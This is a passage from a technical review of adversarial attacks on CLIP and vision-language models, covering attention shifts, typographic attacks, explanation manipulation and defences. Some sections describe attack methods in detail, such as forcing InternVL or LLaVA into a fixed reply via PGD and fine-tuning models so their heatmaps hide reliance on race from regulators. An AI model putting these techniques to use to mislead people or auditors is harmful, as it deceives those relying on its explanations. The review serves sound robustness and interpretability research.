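A more defensible version is that the map reflects an earlier change in the network, which causes the error. For example, the class token may start to draw on the wrong patches. But the shift in the heatmap could also be a by-product of the attack. When PGD lowers the image's match to the true class, the patches' match is likely to fall as well, and it may fall most where it was highest. If the patches on the dog drop from 0.30 to 0.25 and those on the background from 0.27 to 0.26, the normalised heatmap flips from the dog to the background, even though no background patch matches "dog"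 any better than before.

In *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, Kotyan and Vargas (2021) drew Grad-CAM maps for both the true class and the wrongly predicted class, using a ResNet trained on the small images of CIFAR-10. Under PGD, the map for the true class was strongly distorted, but the map for the wrongly predicted class stayed on roughly the same region as the clean map. They concluded that PGD leaves the region of interest intact and changes the activations inside it.

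An attack that changes only a few pixels, but changes them a lot, had nearly the opposite effect. The true-class map hardly moved, while the map for the wrong class moved towards the altered pixels or away from them. This evidence also consists of example images without scores, and the network has no text encoder, so it can't settle what happens in CLIP. Still, it suggests that using the true-class map is a serious weakness in the figure by Yu and colleagues, because that map would be expected to break under PGD whether or not the region had changed.

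Babadi and Karimipour moved CLIP's map without changing its prediction, so a shift in the map isn't enough to cause an error. Even if the shift did cause errors, restoring the map would not restore the prediction when the attack had another way of changing it, such as raising another class's score.

### What would show causation

A better test would intervene inside the network. In one attention head, the class token receives Σ av, the sum of the value vectors v multiplied by the attention weights a. Write a′ and v′ for the same quantities in the attacked image. The attack changes what the class token receives by

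Σ a′v′ − Σ av = Σ (a′ − a)v + Σ a(v′ − v) + Σ (a′ − a)(v′ − v)

The sum with (a′ − a)v is the effect of moving weight to other tokens, which is what people usually mean by a shift in attention. The sum with a(v′ − v) is the effect of changed content at the same tokens. The last sum is non-zero only if both the weights and the content change, so it can't be attributed to either change alone.

Researchers can separate these effects by activation patching, which copies an internal quantity from one run of a model into another. Copying the clean attention weights a into the attacked run gives Σ av′. If the prediction recovers, the error depended on the shift in weights. Copying the attacked weights into the clean run gives Σ a′v. If the prediction becomes wrong, the shift was enough to cause an error by itself. A control would copy weights from a run on an image with random noise of the same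 size as the attack.

The two experiments can disagree because of the interaction term. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary activation patching mixes a component's own effect with such interactions. In a well-studied circuit of the language model GPT-2, this made some components look unimportant and others look more important than they were. Researchers should therefore run the test in both directions, and on groups of heads as well as single heads.

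*Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses activation patching to find where image-text models fail to combine image and text. It traces the failures to the pooled and projected output in contrastive encoders, the family that includes CLIP, and to the middle and late cross-attention layers in text-generating models. No one seems to have run such an experiment on CLIP under PGD attacks.

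A different kind of attack heavily changes one small area of the image. In a vision transformer, this can draw nearly all of a token's attention weight to the altered patch. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) reports that raising the temperature of the attention softmax, which spreads the weights more evenly, made the model more robust to these attacks and rarely reduced clean accuracy. This suggests that the shift in attention caused some of the damage. PGD at 1/255 spreads its changes over the whole image, so it may not work the same way.

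### Text written on the image

The best causal evidence on attention in CLIP comes from typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an object or overlays it on a photograph. CLIP learned to read from its training data, so it may label a gun "banana" if that word is written on it. The added word is plainly visible, so no attack radius applies.

In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (April 2026), Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues audited 22 models on such images and on other natural variations. They tested three of OpenAI's CLIP models, another CLIP with a ResNet encoder, and six adversarially fine-tuned models that they call Robust CLIP (four trained with FARE, two with TeCoA). The other twelve were from the SigLIP2, PaLiGemma2 and BLIP2 families. The tasks were classification, segmentation and answering questions about images, but not every model was tested on every task.

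For classification, they used ImageNet photographs overlaid with wrong class names, and RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading labels physically attached. They also used ImageNet-A, which contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers get wrong, and a set of generated animal pictures. To make the animal pictures, they used a genetic algorithm to evolve an image generator's prompts over eight generations, until the pictures often fooled a classifier.

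Standard CLIP scored 38.25% on the generated animals. Robust CLIP scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, lower than standard CLIP on both. Training against small pixel changes therefore did not help with these variations, and may have made the models worse at them.

Jia and colleagues drew class-specific heatmaps by multiplying attention weights by their gradients, keeping the positive values, averaging over heads and combining the layers. On images with added text, CLIP's heatmaps concentrated on the text instead of the object. Robust CLIP's heatmaps were smoother and less concentrated, but were still sensitive to the text. The text had less effect on BLIP2 and SigLIP2 as long as the object was clear. On ImageNet-A, the heatmaps of CLIP, Robust CLIP and BLIP2 were diffuse, while SigLIP2's stayed closer to the object.

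Jia and colleagues describe these patterns from example images without scoring them. Photographs from ImageNet-A and photographs of objects with real stickers also have no clean versions to compare with, so the "shift" is relative to where a person would expect the hot spot to be. Still, Robust CLIP is a useful warning, because its maps looked calmer even though its accuracy was lower.

They also switched off CLIP's attention heads one at a time. Under typographic attacks, some heads were disproportionately active on text, and masking certain individual heads changed accuracy by more than 15%. For ImageNet-A and the generated animals, they found no consistent pattern across heads, so the cause of those errors is probably spread through the network.

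Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, varied the attention weights directly. From the second half of CLIP's layers, they selected heads in which the class token attends more to patches with text, amounting to at most 10.1% of all heads. In these heads they set the class token's weight on itself to a value α and rescaled its weights on the patches to add up to 1 − α. Raising α made typographic attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. In their example, the probability of "firearm" for a gun labelled "banana" rises from 3.2% to 75.4%.

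In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) applied the same intervention to five sizes of CLIP with α = 1, so that the selected heads passed nothing from the patches to the class token. They selected heads whose learned features depended most on patches with text. Average accuracy rose from 55.1% to 70.8% on RTA-100, and from 45.6% to 75.8% and 55.1% to 71.6% on two other sets of labelled objects. On clean images from 100 ImageNet classes, it fell from 81.5% to 81.1%. A weaker version, which suppressed a head only when its output was unusually large, kept most of the gain, with 69.4% on RTA-100.

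These experiments show that attention in particular heads helps cause typographic errors, which the heatmaps alone could not show. They don't show that restoring a map repairs a prediction. Rescaling with α changes the total weight on the patches but not their relative weights, so a normalised heatmap of the altered head would look the same before and after, except at α = 1, when the patches have no weight left to plot. Setting α = 1 also stops the head from passing on the patches' content. This keeps the written word from influencing the prediction through those heads, and it works without moving the hot spot back to the object.

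### Models that generate text

In models such as LLaVA, the language model's attention weights show how much each word of the answer draws on the image versus the question. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked these weights in InternVL-2.5-8B while PGD altered an image to force the fixed reply "Sorry, I cannot assist with it." As the attack progressed, the reply's tokens gave more weight to image tokens and less to text tokens in a few heads of the middle layers. Most other heads changed little.

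They then paired the attacked image with new questions. When the attack still worked, the image continued to dominate those heads, and when it failed, this pattern broke down. The plots show selected heads in one layer, not an average over a dataset. Unlike a CLIP map, the plots show the balance between image and question, which could shift toward the image without any hot spot moving within it.

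To test whether the pattern matters, Wang, Liu and colleagues added a penalty to the attack's loss that applies when the average weight on image tokens is less than a set multiple of the average weight on text tokens. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced the attacker's reply.

| Model | Attack | Same question | Similar questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | PGD | 69.2 | 52.0 | 23.8 |
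| LLaVA-1.5 | With attention term | 98.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 |
| InternVL-2.5 | PGD | 92.8 | 34.1 | 3.5 |
| InternVL-2.5 | With attention term | 97.8 | 97.1 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | PGD | 26.8 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | With attention term | 88.0 | 79.0 | 66.2 |

On InternVL-2.5, plain PGD already worked on the original question but almost never on unrelated ones, so the new attack's gain fits the idea that the attention pattern helps the attack carry over. But some of the improvement may come from better optimisation. The new attack also shrinks its step size as it goes, and on Qwen2.5-VL it more than tripled the success rate even on the original question, where the attack didn't need to carry over. It still acts through the pixels, so it changes the values along with the weights, and the results can't separate their effects.

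*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares how much attention image regions receive with how strongly attacks on them affect the loss. For 50 image-text pairs on LLaVA-7B, LLaVA-13B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the correlation was positive in most layers, and strongest in layers 17, 6 and 29 respectively. Attention can therefore help an attacker choose which regions to attack, but this correlation does not show whether the attack then changes the attention.

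*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) compares attention before and after an attack, and it includes the random-noise control that the CLIP figure lacks. The model is OpenVLA, which turns an image and an instruction into robot movements. Random noise left attention from the instruction's words largely stable, while an adversarial patch drew it to the patch and away from the robot arm and the relevant objects. The comparison relies on heatmaps, with three sampled words for the first layer. The patch also adds something new to the scene that can draw attention, as the written word does in a typographic attack.

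## How the maps can be changed while the prediction stays the same

An attacker can also change the map without changing the prediction, which is called explanation manipulation. In an example from Babadi and Karimipour, a model still correctly reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray, but its heatmap marks an irrelevant area, so the radiologist may doubt the diagnosis. Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on vision-only classifiers, and most of the evidence still comes from them.

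### Changing the image

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. They tested maps made from plain derivatives and from two related methods, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compare the image with a reference image. Their attacks work like PGD, except that each step increases the change in the map instead of the classification error. One attack lowers the scores of the most important pixels, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third shifts the map towards a chosen region. In one example, the map for a truck moves to the cloud above it.

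They kept the image with the largest map change from the steps of each attack that preserved the original label. The labels therefore stayed the same by construction, and they report that the model's confidence hardly changed either. The first two attacks reduced the overlap between maps far more than random noise of the same size did. But even noise at a radius of 8/255 left an average overlap of less than 30% in the top 1,000 pixels. The overall shape of the map survived the noise, so a low pixel overlap doesn't necessarily mean that a person would see a different heatmap.

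Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made the map match a picture of their choice. In one example, the heatmap spells out "this explanation was manipulated". They adjusted the image x′ to minimise

‖h(x′) − h*‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the map, h* the map the attacker wants, g the network's outputs, x the original image, and γ the importance given to keeping the outputs the same. They tested six kinds of map on the VGG-16 network, with 100 random ImageNet images for each, and took the map of a second image as the target. None of the images changed class, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001. They set no attack radius, but the attacked images looked very similar to the originals. The attack also worked on three other networks and on CIFAR-10.

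### Why the gradient can turn while the score stays put

A gradient-based map depends on the slope of the score at one point, and a function's slope can change quickly even if its value doesn't. For example, a model might compute its score from two pixels as

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.001 · sin(1000 · x₂)

The derivatives are 1 for the first pixel and cos(1000 · x₂) for the second. At x₂ = 0 both are 1, so each pixel gets half of the normalised map. If the attacker raises x₂ by 0.00157, less than half a brightness step, the score changes by only 0.001, but the second derivative falls to 0 and the first pixel gets the whole map.

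Dombrowski and colleagues describe this geometrically. All the images with a given score form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient is at right angles to that surface. An attacker who keeps the score constant moves along the surface, so the gradient turns only if the surface bends. They proved a limit on how far it can turn between two images p and p₀ on the surface:

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀)

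Here h is the gradient scaled to length 1, d is the distance along the surface, λ is the strongest curvature nearby, and C depends on the network's weights. The theorem applies to networks with the softplus activation, (1/β) · ln(1 + exp(βz)). A larger β makes softplus more like ReLU, max(0, z), which has a kink at zero. The bound grows with β, so it provides no guarantee for an ordinary ReLU network. It is only an upper bound, so it shows that low curvature protects the map but not that high curvature makes an attack succeed.

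Ghorbani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. If the attacker changes the image by δ, the gradient changes by roughly Hδ. However, their simplest example doesn't explain why an attack would change a map. The example is a score q(w·x), where w is a fixed set of weights and q is a non-linear function. The gradient of this score is always a multiple of w, so an attack scales every pixel's derivative by the same factor. Dividing by the sum, as they do with their own maps, cancels that factor. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021) use this kind of function as their model of a stable explanation in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*.

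More complex networks don't have this property. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that changes the map most with the direction that changes the score most, and describe the two as orthogonal. This would explain why an attacker can change the map while barely changing the score.

They also argue that the attack reveals fragility in the network rather than a flaw in the map method. Plain derivatives correctly measure the network's sensitivity at one exact image, both before and after the attack. That seems right, but it does little to help a user who wants to know which part of the photograph the answer depends on, since a barely visible change can still greatly alter the map.

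### Changing the weights instead of the image

Someone who controls the model can change its weights so that it produces misleading maps for ordinary images. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer who hides an income model's reliance on race from a regulator. They fine-tuned three ImageNet classifiers with the usual classification loss plus a term that rewarded misleading maps. In one version, this term moved the regions highlighted by Grad-CAM to the edges of every image. By their own threshold, this worked on 89.2% of 10,000 validation images for VGG19, 97.3% for ResNet50 and 81.8% for DenseNet121. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points.

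A harder version swapped the maps of two classes, so that in a picture containing both an African elephant and a fire engine, the elephant map highlighted the fire engine and the fire engine map highlighted the elephant. With Grad-CAM, the swap worked on ResNet50 for 76.0% of the test images for one class and 87.5% for the other, but it almost never worked on DenseNet121.

Heo and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had changed what the model relied on, in which case the new maps would have been correct. They took a DenseNet121 whose Grad-CAM they had altered to hide the most important pixels, then perturbed the image in order of importance and measured the effect on the prediction. When the order came from the original map, the original and altered models responded almost identically. The order from the false map had less effect than a random order. The altered model therefore still relied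 on much the same regions as before, even though its map highlighted others.

This matters for map alignment, which also fine-tunes a model with one loss term for the prediction and another for the map. Map alignment aims for a stable map rather than a false one, but the experiment shows that training can satisfy a map term without changing what the prediction depends on. Heo and colleagues also altered the Grad-CAM maps of an adversarially trained ResNet50 while its accuracy on PGD-attacked images held up, so a robust model can still have a misleading map.

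*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains mathematically why it is easy to change a map without changing the prediction. It treats the data as lying on a surface within the much larger space of possible inputs. A model's scores on the surface fix its derivatives along the surface but not at right angles to it. Someone retraining the model can therefore choose the derivatives at right angles freely without changing its answers on the data. Gradient-based maps include these derivatives, so the maps change too.

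In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) produced any Grad-CAM map they wanted without retraining the network. They added one channel to the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and filled it with large values in the shape of the desired map. They connected this channel strongly to the next layer and cancelled its contribution with a constant, so it dominated the map without affecting the scores. Accuracy was 71.594%, compared with 71.592% before, a difference they attribute to rounding.

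In another version, the extra channel stays empty unless the image contains a smiley sticker. Without a sticker, the altered network produces exactly the same map as the original, so an inspector who tried only ordinary photographs would not notice the alteration. With stickers, the map highlights the stickers, while both networks have an accuracy of 69.048%.

The sticker version relies on a weakness in Grad-CAM that *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) aims to remove. A softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Grad-CAM differentiates a single score, so the added amount affects its map. DiffGradCAM differentiates the class score minus the average of the other scores, so the added amount cancels out.

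Piland and colleagues tested this on four networks they had fine-tuned to highlight the edges of the image. The table gives the mean squared difference between the maps before and after fine-tuning, so lower is better.

| | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| DiffGradCAM | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |

On unaltered networks the two methods gave nearly identical maps, so the protection has little downside there. But it failed on ConvNeXt, the most recent of the four designs. The fine-tuning also doesn't appear to have targeted DiffGradCAM's maps, as an attacker who knew about the method would.

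### X-Shift, an attack on CLIP's text-guided map

Babadi and Karimipour presented X-Shift, an attack that changes the image but not CLIP's weights, at a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It moves the patch vectors towards a text the attacker chooses, such as "ground", while trying to keep the class token's prediction at the original class, such as "bench". They say the attack needs no access to the model's parameters, but it uses gradients computed through the model. Computing these gradients is easy for CLIP, whose weights are public, and much harder for a model that users can only query.

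A text-guided map contains no derivatives, so curvature isn't needed to explain how an attacker could change it without changing the prediction. The attacker can adjust about 150,000 pixel values. To a first approximation, holding the image embedding fixed would constrain only a few hundred degrees of freedom, leaving plenty for changing the 49 patch similarities of ViT-B/32.

They tested three CLIP models on ImageNet and on two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and COCO. The table gives the overlap (IoU) between the top patches before and after the attack, so a lower figure means a larger shift in the map.

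| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.487 | 0.450 | 0.551 |
| Flickr30k | 0.841 | 0.867 | 0.727 |
| COCO | 0.611 | 0.556 | 0.583 |

These figures mean that roughly 62% to 71% of the top patches stayed in the top group on ImageNet. On Flickr30k, 84% to 93% stayed, which hardly supports the claim that the attack redirects maps consistently across datasets. Without a random-noise control, it isn't clear that this smaller shift exceeds what harmless noise would cause.

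It is also unclear which map the overlap describes. Babadi and Karimipour compute it for "a target concept", and elsewhere in the paper the target is usually the attacker's text. If it is here too, the overlap scores compare two maps for "ground", whereas someone checking a prediction of "bench" would look at the map for "bench". Their example heatmaps show visible shifts, but examples can't replace the missing averages.

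They then showed images attacked on one model to the other two. The direct attacks are on the diagonal.

| Attacked on | Shown to ViT-B/16 | Shown to ViT-B/32 | Shown to ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.441 | 0.706 | 0.684 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.588 | 0.575 | 0.632 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.782 | 0.857 | 0.471 |

Attacks made on ViT-B/32 transferred best to other models, and they shifted ViT-B/16's map almost as much as ViT-B/32's own. Attacks made on ViT-L/14 transferred poorly. Noise may again explain the higher overlaps. The columns also may not be strictly comparable, because Babadi and Karimipour describe a 7 × 7 grid for all the models, but ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 divide a 224-pixel image into grids of 14 × 14 and 16 × 16 patches.

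They also drew maps with other methods, including ScoreCAM and RISE, and report that these maps shifted too. But they say those methods give diffuse, low-quality maps of CLIP even on clean images.

### Whether X-Shift kept the predictions

The main evidence that predictions stayed the same is the largest change in any class's probability, which was 0.004 for two of the three models on ImageNet and 0.000 in the other seven combinations of model and dataset. But Babadi and Karimipour also ran ordinary attacks that did change the label, and the largest probability change in those ranged from only 0.0014 to 0.0061. The 0.004 on ImageNet lies within that range, so it cannot establish that the labels stayed the same.

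This is probably because the X-Shift paper's prediction formula leaves out CLIP's temperature. Without it, the probabilities in the earlier example would be 34.4% for "dog", 33.4% for "cat" and 32.1% for "goldfish". Raising the "cat" cosine from 0.26 to 0.30 changes the prediction, but no probability changes by more than 0.9 percentage points. With CLIP's usual temperature, the same increase would raise "cat" from just under 5% to 73%.

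More classes make the changes in probability even smaller. With 80 classes and no temperature, each probability is about 0.0125, and a lead of 0.01 in cosine similarity becomes a lead of roughly 0.0001 in probability. The label could therefore change even when the change in probability rounds to 0.000.

The other evidence is that the image embedding stayed similar. On ImageNet, the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked embeddings was about 0.81 for both ViT-B models. For embeddings of unit length, that is a squared distance of about 0.39. This is about twice FARE's squared distance in the TRAG experiments, where FARE lost most of the original CLIP's correct answers. X-Shift uses directions meant to preserve the answer, so it may well lose fewer correct answers, but the cosine similarity alone doesn't show that.

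Babadi and Karimipour tabulate whether the label changed for only two cases, an aeroplane on ViT-L/14 and a cat on ViT-B/32. Both kept their label, with overlaps of 0.225 and 0.500 at a radius of 4/255. These cases show that an attacker can shift CLIP's map without changing its prediction, but they give very little evidence of how often this works. Counting the unchanged labels over each dataset would have shown how often it does.

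The same table compares X-Shift with the attacks that changed the label, which had a radius of 128/255, half the full brightness range. All of these attacks gave lower overlaps than X-Shift on the same model, from 0.06 to 0.38. This contradicts Babadi and Karimipour's conclusion that such attacks fail to reproduce X-Shift's effect on the map, although the attacks did not keep the label as X-Shift does. Attacks with such a large radius are a poor comparison, and PGD at 4/255 would have been more informative.

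### Whether the map-moving loss moves the map

Babadi and Karimipour ran an ablation to find out which parts of X-Shift do the work.

| Version | Overlap of top patches | Largest probability change |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 0.786 | 0.000066 |
| Map-moving loss only | 0.818 | 0.000060 |
| Without the map-moving loss | 0.724 | 0.000540 |

The paper interprets this as showing that the map-moving loss is the main cause of the shift and that the map barely changes without it. But measured by overlap, the map shifted most in the version without that loss and least in the version that used only that loss. The paper also attributes the larger probability change to removing the terms that protect the prediction, although that change occurred in the version that kept those terms.

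One possible explanation is that the version without the map-moving loss still contains a term that can change the map by itself, by making each patch match the attacker's text better than any other class. The map-moving loss raises the similarity of the patches that match the attacker's text best and lowers it for the rest. If the overlap is measured on the map for that same text, this would tend to keep the same patches ranked highest and strengthen the map without moving it. The similarity to the attacker's text hardly differs between the versions (0.236 to 0.241), so the ablation gives little reason to credit any one part of the attack.

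### Defending the maps

Most defences try to make the map vary more slowly with the image. Dombrowski and colleagues compute the map with softplus (β around 1) instead of ReLU and leave the network that makes the prediction unchanged. As they lowered β, the maps of attacked images returned to their original form. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, worked about as well, but it typically needs 10 to 50 copies, while softplus needs a single pass. Dombrowski and colleagues also attacked the smoothed maps directly and found them considerably harder to manipulate, though not immune.

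Smoothing also helps against altered weights. When Heo and colleagues tried to change a model's SmoothGrad maps, the model lost about 10 percentage points of top-5 accuracy before the false maps looked convincing, compared with about one point for ordinary maps.

Tang and colleagues doubt that softplus is enough, because earlier attacks succeeded despite replacing ReLU with softplus. This objection seems weak, because Ghorbani and colleagues used softplus to approximate ReLU closely so they could compute second derivatives, whereas the defence depends on making β small.

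Other researchers train the network to have lower curvature. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) combines softplus with weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and a penalty on the size of the Hessian. In one of its experiments, stronger penalties kept the maps more similar under random noise, which is an easier test than a deliberate attack. Computing the exact Hessian usually takes too much computation, and the experiments in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) use it only for small tabular datasets. Instead of lowering curvature, the method proposed in that paper widens the gaps between the features' scores, so that a small change is less likely to alter their order. This could suit CLIP, whose patch similarities lie close together.

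Tang and colleagues avoid second derivatives. Their training method, ATEX, moves each image at right angles to its gradient and trains the network to give the same output there, which indirectly keeps the gradient's direction steady. They tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, with a network of only two convolutional layers. Under an attack with a radius of 0.08 (about 20/255), the rank correlation between the clean and attacked maps was 0.686, compared with 0.536 for a softplus network, and the top-k overlap was 0.702, compared with 0.484. The gains were smaller on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and in one setting the top-k overlap was slightly worse, at 0.699 compared with 0.732.

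They considered directly training the map of a changed image to match the clean image's map, which is essentially map alignment. They rejected this because it needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, and because it treats the clean map as correct when that map may be defective. Only the objection about the clean map applies to CLIP's text-guided maps.

A less demanding defence is to average several kinds of map. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) reports that an attack on guided backpropagation worked much less well on another method, layer-wise relevance propagation. In the same experiments, an average of several maps largely kept its original form even when the attack targeted the average. On 100 images in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020), the averaged map had a correlation of 0.54,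 compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for four single methods. On the top 10% of pixels, it scored 0.24, compared with 0.40 to 0.49. Lower scores are better, presumably because they measure how closely the map matches the one the attacker wanted.

Averaging gives less protection if the attacker changes the weights. Heo and colleagues found that altering a model to fool layer-wise relevance propagation often made its Grad-CAM maps misleading too, while altering it to fool Grad-CAM usually had less effect on the other methods.

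None of these defences seems to have been tested on an image-text model. The papers from 2019 and 2020 predate CLIP, and Babadi and Karimipour leave defences to future work. Some would need adapting. The softplus substitution, for example, doesn't apply directly because CLIP's vision transformers already use a smooth activation function instead of ReLU. Averaging text-guided maps over noisy copies of an image would be simple to try because each copy needs only one pass through the network. Averaging could make the map more stable, but it wouldn't correct a map that already highlights the background.

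## Training CLIP to keep its text-guided map under attack

Yu and colleagues proposed TGA-ZSR (Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Robustness) in 2024, after seeing CLIP's maps shift under attack. The method trains CLIP so that its map of an attacked image matches the original model's map of the clean image. It treats the clean map as correct, as does the direct matching that Tang and colleagues rejected for image classifiers. In 2026 the group added Comp-TGA, which uses a different map but is otherwise the same.

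### One training step

TGA-ZSR uses two versions of CLIP's image encoder. One keeps its original weights throughout. The other starts as an exact copy, and training updates all of its weights. The text encoder stays frozen. Each batch contains 128 images from Tiny-ImageNet, and one training step goes as follows:

1. PGD attacks the trainable copy with two steps of 1/255, within a radius of 1/255, to raise its classification loss.
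2. The copy processes the attacked images, which gives class probabilities and patch vectors.
3. The copy also processes the clean images, and so does the frozen original.
4. Multiplying each set of patch vectors by the text embedding of the image's true class gives three maps per image.
5. The optimiser adjusts the copy's weights to lower the total loss.

Yu and colleagues describe PGD as starting from the clean image, not from a random point. Because the step size equals the radius, the first step moves every colour value up or down by one brightness level. In the second step, values whose gradient has changed sign return to where they started, and the others stay at the limit. Each colour value in an attacked training image therefore differs from its clean value by one brightness level or not at all.

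The total loss is

L = CE(P(x′), y) + α · L_refine + β · L_constrain

CE is the loss that TeCoA uses, the classification error on the attacked image x′. The other two terms compare maps:

L_refine = (1/N) Σ ‖A(x′) − A₀(x)‖

L_constrain = (1/N) Σ ‖A(x) − A₀(x)‖

A is the copy's map, A₀ the frozen original's map, N the number of images, and ‖·‖ the L2 distance. The refinement loss moves the copy's map of the attacked image towards the original's map of the clean one. The constraint loss keeps the copy's map of the clean image close to the original's. Yu and colleagues set α to 0.08 and β to 0.05 for TGA-ZSR, and both to 0.10 for Comp-TGA. Both formulas compare whole maps patch by patch, although Yu and colleagues call the refinement "local" and the constraint "global".

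When training begins, the two models are identical, so the constraint loss is zero. It starts to matter once the classification loss has moved the copy's weights. The two map losses share the target A₀(x), so together they limit how far the copy's own map can move under attack:

‖A(x′) − A(x)‖ ≤ ‖A(x′) − A₀(x)‖ + ‖A(x) − A₀(x)‖

The constraint loss can't do this alone, because it places no limit on the map of the attacked image.

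TGA-ZSR's refinement loss resembles FARE's, but it matches the patch similarities instead of the embedding that CLIP classifies with. Unlike PMG-AFT's frozen model, TGA-ZSR's processes only clean images, so the attack can't corrupt the target.

### The map losses in numbers

Take an image with four patches, with the dog in the first one. The table gives possible similarities to "dog" partway through training.

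| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, clean image | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Trained copy, attacked image | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Trained copy, clean image | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The attack has moved the hot spot to the fourth patch. The refinement loss is √(0.12² + 0.16²) = 0.20, and the constraint loss is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. With TGA-ZSR's weights, these losses add 0.016 and 0.0025 to the total loss.

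These amounts are very small compared with the classification loss. If the copy gives "dog" a probability of 40% on the attacked image, that loss is −ln 0.40 = 0.92. Increasing the image's cosine similarity with "dog" by just 0.01 would raise the probability to 64% and lower the total loss by 0.48. Restoring the entire map would lower it by 0.016, a thirtieth as much. A real map has 49 patches instead of four, but that would typically make the distances only three or four times larger.

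Map terms this weak should hardly affect training, yet in the experiments they raise robust accuracy by more than ten points. The code therefore probably computes them on a larger scale than the example does. It may not scale the patch vectors to unit length, or it may enlarge the maps before comparing them. Going from 7 × 7 to 224 × 224 turns each value into about 1,024 values, which multiplies the L2 distance by about 32. The formulas don't specify these details, so it is hard to judge from the weight of 0.08 how much the map losses affect training.

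At any scale, the map losses leave most of the features unconstrained. In ViT-B/32, the 49 patch vectors have 512 numbers each, about 25,000 in total, and the map reduces them to 49. A patch vector can move in any direction perpendicular to the true class's text embedding without changing either loss. Neither loss includes the class token, so the map losses can affect the prediction only through the weights the class token shares with the patches.

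### Comp-TGA and its second sentence

To correct clean maps that highlight irrelevant regions, Comp-TGA computes a second map, A_non, for the sentence "This is not a photo of a [class]". It is meant to pick out the background. The complementary map is

A_comp(x) = A(x) ⊙ (1 − A_non(x))

where ⊙ multiplies the two maps patch by patch. A patch keeps a high score only if it matches the class sentence and doesn't match the negated one. Comp-TGA then uses A_comp in place of A in both map losses.

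The next table gives an example with maps scaled from 0 to 1. The class map gives the tree too high a score, and the negated sentence corrects it. The last row shows what would happen if CLIP ignored the word "not" and produced the same map for both sentences.

| | Dog | Grass | Tree | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class map | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Map for the negated sentence | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
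| Complementary map | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Complementary map if CLIP ignored "not" | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0 |

In that last case, the map no longer highlights the dog and instead highlights the tree most strongly. The method seems to need a text encoder that can distinguish "a photo of a dog" from "not a photo of a dog".

There is good reason to doubt that CLIP understands negation. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, built a benchmark of 79,000 examples with images, videos and medical scans. The models had to retrieve images from descriptions containing a negation, or choose the right caption when some captions were negated, and they often performed at chance level. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) describes the failure as a strong "affirmation bias", meaning that the models tend to treat negated sentences as positive. It also reports that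 earlier attempts to train CLIP on negated captions have not solved the problem.

Larger models that generate text also struggle with negation. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 two-choice questions and found that they did much worse on negated questions than on the originals. Those models answer through a language model, so the result is less relevant to CLIP's text encoder. Alhamoud and colleagues worked on CLIP itself and tried to improve it by fine-tuning it on millions of synthetic negated captions. Comp-TGA keeps the original text encoder and does not include such training.

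None of these studies looked at maps of patches. Even if CLIP handles negation too poorly to find a photograph without a dog, a negated sentence could still give a different map from the positive one. The maps do differ in the examples Yu and colleagues show, of penguins, eagles, lobsters and bears. The map for the negated sentence marks the background, and the complementary map marks the animal.

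This could happen without CLIP understanding "not". Li and colleagues found that CLIP's maps favour the background and change little even when the text is an empty string. If "not" only weakened the match with the animal, that background pattern could remain.

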